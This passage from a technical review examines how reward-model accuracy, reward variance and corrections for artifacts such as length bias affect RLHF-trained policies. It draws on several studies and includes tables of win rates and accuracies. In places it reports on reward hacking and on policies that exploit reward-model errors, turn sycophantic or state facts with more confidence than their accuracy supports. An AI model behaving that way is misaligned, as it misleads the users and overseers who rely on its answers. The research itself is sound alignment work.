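The compressed gold reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the uncompressed gold reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. The gain in gold reward after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,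 at 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and the compressed one strongly influences them. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so without the compressed model, the experiment couldn't be used to determine which of the two made a reward model better for training the policy. The experiment shows that low variance slows training, but not how often accurate reward models have such low variance in practice.

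The table also supports the earlier point about unfamiliar responses. The reward model trained without the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on those responses. Razin and colleagues report that such reward models worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses. The results may differ because Razin and colleagues varied how much each reward model was trained on the policy's responses, while Wen and colleagues varied label noise.

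Low reward variance mainly slows training. When policies were trained for longer on a proxy reward model, their gold reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes declined. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A developer with a small training budget might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model that gives the policy's responses clearly different scores, while one who plans to train for longer has more reason to value accuracy.

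Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. Suppose A and B are both excellent responses, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another gives a high score only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The second is better for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A.

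Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. Differences in reward variance may also be one reason why the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 did badly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

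### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead classify errors by how they affect the rise in true reward during training. Their analysis uses a simple policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. When responses share no features, each one's score inside the policy (its logit) grows at the rate

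π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of response y. A response gains ground if it scores above the policy's average, and gains it faster if the policy already writes it often.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless:

- **Errors on responses that score below the policy's average.** If a bad response should score −0.9 but scores −0.5, and the average is 0, the policy still moves away from it. This would matter if the response were actually the best one.
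- **Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes.** These have little effect because π(y) is close to zero, but only for a limited time. The longer training lasts, the rarer the response has to be, and the probability at which the proof guarantees safety shrinks exponentially with training time.

The time limit explains why the worthless response in the earlier example could still dominate a fully trained policy. A response with a frequency of one in 10,000 also isn't very rare in reinforcement learning. Each of Wang and colleagues' runs sampled 307,200 responses, so such a response would appear about 30 times even if training never made it more likely.

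An error in the reward model can help by steering the policy away from a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.46. Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 260 times as fast as the best one's, so the policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre response. Further improvement is then slow, because the gradient almost vanishes when a policy nearly always gives the same response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it.

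Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. They confirmed the effect in simulations with the same rewards. But the error may bring no benefit if the mediocre and best responses share features, because learning the mediocre response can then help the policy learn the best one.

Harmful errors also come in two kinds. The familiar one is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead the policy to settle on the bad response. The other is giving a common bad response a middling score, which can keep the policy producing that response for a long time before moving away from it.

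Shang and colleagues illustrated the second kind with rewards calculated by a program. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the stricter reward failed, so the starting policy's probability of meeting each constraint doesn't fully determine which reward works better.

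They then used the classification to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't treat a misranked pair as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, since the policy is unlikely to move towards that response. For example, if the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.4 and the policy averages 0.6, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. The developer has to sample from the policy to estimate its average, but this takes little compute compared with training the policy.

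Shang and colleagues compared the two measures by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in gold reward, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to a better policy. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and some were negative. The pattern was similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

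Another adjustment, which gave less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write, didn't consistently help. Errors on improbable responses therefore don't seem to be the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these runs. Harm-aware accuracy seems to be a modest improvement on ordinary accuracy, which is a weak predictor. It uses only the starting policy's average, so it can't reveal an artifact that begins to increase the policy's reward later in training.

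### When the preference ignores the prompt

When a reward model favors a feature regardless of the prompt, the error is systematic, so the strength of the preference matters much more than the number of test pairs it reverses. The feature can be common in the test data. For example, bullet points may appear in half of the test responses but rarely in replies to someone who is grieving, and a reward model that gives bullet points higher scores everywhere will reward them in those replies too.

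Such a preference adds variance to the reward, so low variance is usually not the problem. Suppose that the quality part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the policy's responses to a prompt, half of the responses have bullet points, and the reward model adds 0.5 for them. If bullet points are unrelated to quality, quality contributes 0.04 to the variance and bullet points contribute 0.0625. About 61% of the variance then comes from the artifact, and the policy can learn it quickly because it raises the reward on every prompt. A developer who selected this reward model for its high variance would be selecting it partly because of its bias.

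The preference can still be harmless on some prompts. A garbled answer with bullet points may score below the policy's average despite the bonus, and training would then make the policy less likely to produce it. The preference would also do less harm if the policy rarely wrote in the preferred style, but most language models already write long, formatted answers often enough for training to find them. A preference against a common style could help if answers in that style are usually mediocre, but Shang and colleagues' theory suggests that the same preference could help one policy and harm another.

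## Does correcting the reward model produce a better policy?

Researchers can test this by training one reward model in the ordinary way and another with a correction, then optimising the same starting policy against each. In two studies of preferences that ignore the prompt, the corrected reward models were more accurate, and language-model judges rated the resulting policies as better. Neither study used reinforcement learning. In a 2026 experiment that did, penalising length made a policy less accurate and more confident.

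### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues corrected the training data. They shuffled the dataset twice, which matched each example with two others at random. Each prompt then had six responses: its own preferred and rejected ones, and four borrowed from the other two examples. Six responses make 15 pairs, which they labelled as follows:

- The original pair keeps the annotator's label.
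- In the eight pairs that match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, the prompt's own response wins, even if the annotator had rejected it.
- The six pairs of borrowed responses are ties, so the reward model should give each response a probability of one half.

This labelling assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. That is reasonable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

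The added pairs weaken the link between artifacts and winning without anyone having to identify the artifacts. In about 60% of the original pairs, the preferred response was the longer one. In the eight added pairs with a winner, both the winner and the loser are equally likely to be a response that annotators had preferred or one they had rejected. The longer response should therefore win about half of these eight pairs, and about 51% of all nine pairs with a winner. The same arithmetic applies to bold type or a stock phrase. The ties also help, because the reward model's loss now increases when it favours a bulleted answer over an unbulleted one and both are irrelevant.

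The original data contained about 700,000 pairs, so the full procedure would have added almost 10 million, most of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the additions, and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This gave 2.4 million training examples in total. By these figures, the ordinary reward model was wrong by that much on roughly a third of the additions it was run on. Many of these were probably ties in which it scored one of two irrelevant answers clearly higher than the other.

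Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the augmented data removes any influence of artifacts on the label, but this seems too strong. A reward model could learn to rank on-topic responses above off-topic ones, score two off-topic responses equally, and still favor the longer of two on-topic responses. That rule fits every added pair, and it fits the original pairs as well as a pure length rule does. The added data make an artifact less useful for lowering the loss, but only experiments can show whether the reward model stops using it.

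### Better ratings with shorter answers

Both reward models started from the same 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. On RewardBench, the correction raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%). Accuracy fell slightly on easy chat pairs and from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning didn't rise, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because most of the added pairs only test whether a response belongs to its prompt, which doesn't help the model tell a right solution from a wrong one.

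They then used each reward model for best-of-n selection and for labeling DPO pairs. The table gives the policies' win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | Corrected | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
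| Best-of-64 | Corrected | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | Corrected | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | Corrected, without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |

The corrected reward model did better than the ordinary one in every comparison. Increasing the number of candidate responses from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15.1 points with the corrected reward model and by 3.7 points with the ordinary one.

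The DPO result is harder to interpret because the length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, but the raw win rate rose by only 2.2. The new policy's answers won about as often as the old policy's, although they were 29% shorter. That is an improvement for anyone who doesn't want padding, but its size depends on how far one trusts the length correction. The new policy also scored higher on MT-Bench, which doesn't correct for length (8.31 compared with 7.27).

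Both reward models trained for one epoch, but the corrected one had more than three times as many examples and so received more than three times as many updates. Liu and colleagues did not train an ordinary reward model for the same number of updates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of longer training. They also do not report how much results vary between runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

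### How much comes from length alone

ODIN, a 2024 method, corrects only for response length. It splits the reward into a length part, trained to correlate with response length, and a quality part, trained to be uncorrelated with length, so that the policy can train on the quality part alone.

The ODIN policy's length-controlled win rate was 14.8 points higher than the ordinary policy's. That is more than three quarters of the gain from the general correction, so correcting length gave most of the benefit on this measure. But the ODIN policy's raw win rate was 4 points lower than the ordinary policy's. It wrote the shortest answers of all, which a judge that prefers long answers would mark down, so the lower win rate doesn't prove that its answers were worse. On MT-Bench it scored 8.39, slightly higher than the policy trained with the general correction.

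Removing the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.8 points and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, to 8.44. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the pairs in which a prompt's own response is preferred to one borrowed from another prompt.

### A planted phrase

Length is a difficult artifact to study because longer answers are sometimes better, so Liu and colleagues introduced one that could not be related to quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the preferred responses in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model on the result. In the original pairs, only preferred responses had the added phrase, but the augmented data also used responses with the phrase as rejected answers to other prompts.

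They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, added the phrase to each response with a probability between 5% and 50%, and had each reward model choose the best. At 5%, a reward model that ignores the phrase will choose a response containing it about 5% of the time, while one that always prefers the phrase will choose such a response 34% of the time from 8 responses and 96% from 64.

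The corrected reward model chose the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. This is better evidence than the win rates that the method removes artifacts, because it doesn't rely on a judge. However, it covers only one conspicuous phrase, which the researchers inserted themselves. They did not test whether a policy would learn to write it.

### Training first on pairs that need the prompt

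Mao and colleagues kept the original pairs and labels but changed which pairs the reward model trains on first. They choose pairs by the current reward model's prompt-free gap, Δr₂, taken here between the preferred response and the rejected one, so a negative value means that the reward model's prompt-free preference goes against the annotator. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a pair and calculate Δr₂ by scoring both responses under several prompts.
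2. If Δr₂ is below a threshold, put the pair in the next batch. Otherwise, return it to the dataset for later.
3. When the batch is full, update the reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Divide the Δr₂ values just calculated into a low group and a high group, and move the threshold 10% or 20% of the way towards the boundary between them.

A pair can return to the dataset only a limited number of times, which stops the procedure from cycling through the same pairs forever.

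Each update widens the total reward gap between the two responses, through either the prompt-related part or the prompt-free part, Δr₂. If Δr₂ is negative, either change helps, because the reward model learns to use the prompt or loses some of its bias. If Δr₂ is large and positive, the reward model already favours the preferred response under almost any prompt. Another update then either has little effect, because the loss is already small, or strengthens the bias.

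The method doesn't distinguish artifacts from general quality. A pair with a fluent answer and a garbled one will have a large Δr₂, so the method delays training on it, although there is nothing wrong with learning from it. This doesn't seem to have done much harm in practice, since accuracy on ordinary chat pairs rose in all of the main experiments.

Mao and colleagues first tried the method on the two datasets they had built to expose the problem. On the dataset in which the longer response won 80% of pairs, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, with standard deviations of about 1 point over three runs. The pairs in which the shorter response won tended to have lower values of Δr₂, so more of them appeared in the reward model's training batches. But accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

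On the dataset that combined reversed labels with length instructions, prioritised training gave 51.6% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. Ordinary training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0%. Prioritised training therefore avoided nearly all of the loss of accuracy from the reversed copies, but adding the same responses under conflicting instructions did not improve accuracy on this benchmark.

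### Matching the accuracy to the policy

On ordinary preference data, Mao and colleagues compared the standard training method, Liu and colleagues' augmentation, and their own method. Their main accuracy results come from reward models trained on 300,000 pairs from a mixture of datasets, but their policy results come from different reward models, trained on the SHP collection of Reddit preferences. An appendix gives the accuracy of the SHP reward models, which is the right figure to compare with the policy results.

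The table covers reward models and policies built from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last three columns give length-controlled win rates for policies that used the SHP reward models.

| Training method | Accuracy, mixed data | Accuracy, SHP | Best-of-4 | Best-of-32 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72% | 63% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 30.5% |
| Responses from other prompts | 77% | 67% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
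| Prioritised pairs | 82% | 72% | 38.5% | 44.7% | 40.6% |

With the matching accuracies, the three methods rank in the same order on every measure, but the gains in win rate are not proportional to the gains in accuracy. Under DPO, the first 4 points of accuracy came with a 9-point gain in win rate, and the next 5 came with a gain of 1.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Under best-of-32, the corresponding gains were 5.3 and 3.6 points. Three reward models are too few to estimate how much win rate changes with each point of accuracy.

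The results were slightly different for raw win rates. Prioritised training raised them by 2.5 to 3.5 points over standard training in all three tests. Adding responses from other prompts raised the raw win rate by 2.1 points under DPO, left it almost unchanged under best-of-32, and lowered it by 4.1 points under best-of-4. On MT-Bench, both corrections improved the DPO policy, especially on the follow-up questions, where the score rose from 6.51 to 7.46 with the added responses and to 8.03 with prioritised training.

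These experiments also replicate part of the earlier study by applying its method to a different base model. The augmentation again improved accuracy and the length-controlled win rate. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 78% to 82% on the mixed data, so the method does not inevitably cause the loss that Liu and colleagues saw. Mao and colleagues argue that their approach does better because it uses mismatched prompts only to measure the reward model and never trains on artificial pairs. That is plausible, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

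The two studies used only best-of-n and DPO, so neither shows whether a policy trained against the corrected reward model for thousands of updates would learn to exploit its remaining errors.

### A correction tested with PPO

Shen, Chen and colleagues found that reward models often judged inconsistently when someone replaced an instruction or a response with a similar one. In a 2023 experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on such "contrast instructions" and used it to train a policy with PPO. Lamparth and colleagues report that the fine-tuning changed the reward model's accuracy on preference tests by at most one point. But human raters found the resulting policy significantly more useful than the one trained with the original reward model (57.8% versus 50.9%).

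This result is encouraging because the correction dealt with the reward model's use of the prompt, the optimiser was PPO and the judges were people. It also shows that a correction can help the policy while barely improving accuracy. But it was one run with a model that is now very old, and the raters assessed usefulness, not whether any other habit had got worse.

### When a correction causes a different problem

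Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one bias can push the policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Surface features tend to be correlated. A reward model may favour length partly because long answers are often thorough, and may favour a confident tone for similar reasons. Removing the reward for length leaves the reward for confidence, which can then push the policy towards a more confident tone.

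They tested this with GRPO, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the score:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The policy was trained four times for 600 steps at each of three penalty settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the policy must write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

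Its confidence also became less informative. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the policy trained without the penalty expressed more confidence in the correct answer about 72% of the time. With the strongest penalty, this fell to 65%, where chance would be 50%.

In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning by itself. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

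The damage is better established than its cause. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But caveats take up tokens, so a policy trained to give shorter answers may drop them even if confidence doesn't affect the reward. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. Either mechanism could produce the same measurements.

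The penalty was also harsh. With λ = 8, each extra token lowered the score by 0.08 points. The KL coefficient was 0.02, so under the optimal policy each extra token would divide a response's odds by e⁴, or about 55. The policy was clearly still far from that optimum after 600 steps. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much this reward model overvalued length, and training without the penalty had done no measured harm. The experiment shows that a crude correction can make a policy worse, but it is weaker evidence about a correction fitted to a bias that was already doing harm.

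A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

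### Why test scores can't identify a successful correction

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set is a reliable measure of whether a correction has worked. They classify corrections by comparing the optimal policies before and after the correction. A correction succeeds if true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. If true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes, they call it a contaminated success. If another spurious feature changes and true reward does not rise, they call it bias substitution. If true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes, they call it overcorrection.

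Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward model adds all three numbers, and the corrected one adds only confidence and quality. The three numbers are independent in the test set, but length may be correlated with the other two in the reference policy's responses.

All three features have normal distributions with a variance of 1, which makes the optimal policy easy to calculate. (The proof cuts off extreme values to keep the rewards bounded, but this barely changes the results.) Rewarding length raises average length by 1/β. It also raises the average of any feature correlated with length by ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation. Removing the reward for length reverses these changes. With β = 1, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

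| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the true reward and both reward models are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them must be the same too, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response. Only the reference policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it.

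The labels can be misleading, because the two middle rows count as redirection even though confidence falls and the correction has reduced both biases. Lamparth and colleagues' definition includes any change in another spurious feature, up or down. The theorem doesn't depend on counting decreases, because if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 in those rows and the same argument would apply.

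The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, so accuracy may still be a useful, if imperfect, guide. The proof also requires test responses from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy, a developer who knows β and the true rewards can re-weight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

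### Corrections that fail after passing a test

Lamparth and colleagues found a practical example in a length correction by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), which estimates how reward changes with length overall and subtracts that trend from the scores. They applied it to five reward models. The correction appears to have almost completely succeeded on AlpacaEval prompts, where the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

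But best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt, while this correlation is computed across responses to all prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 4. Within each prompt, reward doesn't vary with length. Across the four answers, though, it rises by 0.009 per word. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation but gives the shorter answer to each prompt an advantage of 0.9 points.

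Something similar happened with the real reward models. After the correction, the four strongest favoured shorter responses when comparing responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them the new correlation with length was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K's word problems, all five favoured longer responses. With best-of-n sampling, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one.

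A correction from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did better, improving the policy for four of the five reward models in the new tests. It uses a linear probe to find the direction in a reward model's internal activations that tracks a bias, then removes that direction's contribution to the score. So corrections can work, but the same method can improve the policy with one reward model and make it worse with another.

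### What a convincing test would measure

The remedy is to optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then measure how true quality and each suspected bias have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same changes.

The measurements are difficult to make because the developer needs a judge of quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases, and a list of the biases that might get worse. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two reference policies from different model families. Best-of-n or a short run of PPO or GRPO is enough for the test. They acknowledge that a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", since the policy may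 have exploited something that nobody measured.

If the policy's quality falls after the correction, repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction can help show why. If removing half of the measured length preference improves the policy but removing all of it makes it worse, the full correction was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

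A review of 30 published works on correcting reward biases found none that reported enough to show that the correction improved the policy without causing other problems. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests described above. Another 12 reported better policies but did not report what happened to other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policies.

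This is a high standard, and a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. Many of the 12 works with better policies may have improved them without adding a new bias. A correction that does add one may also be well worth making if the gain in quality is large and the bias is mild.

### How well the earlier gains hold up

The proof about test scores doesn't undermine the main results of Liu and colleagues or Mao and colleagues, because both studies also tested policies. Language-model judges preferred the policies trained with the corrected reward models, in most cases even without an adjustment for length. These preferences are much stronger evidence than the accuracy gains alone.

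Neither study measured expressed confidence, sycophancy or accuracy on open questions, so neither shows that the policies lost one fault without gaining another. The omission matters most for Liu and colleagues, whose DPO policy wrote answers 29% shorter than before. In the GRPO experiment, answers became only 17% shorter while accuracy fell by 15 points. A judge comparing two fluent answers might not notice that one had left out a necessary caveat.

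These corrections may do less harm than a length penalty. A penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they already are, whereas the augmentation only weakens the reward for long ones. The best-of-n results are consistent with this difference. The responses that the corrected reward model scored highest had the same average length with 64 candidates as with 8. If it had rewarded brevity, the average should have fallen with more candidates.

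Both corrections also act on all the preferences that don't depend on the prompt, which leaves the policy fewer artifacts to exploit. They don't remove shortcuts that use the prompt. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour on-topic responses might overrate answers that repeat the question, and a policy could exploit that on every prompt. Neither study tested for this, and best-of-n could easily have failed to reveal it.
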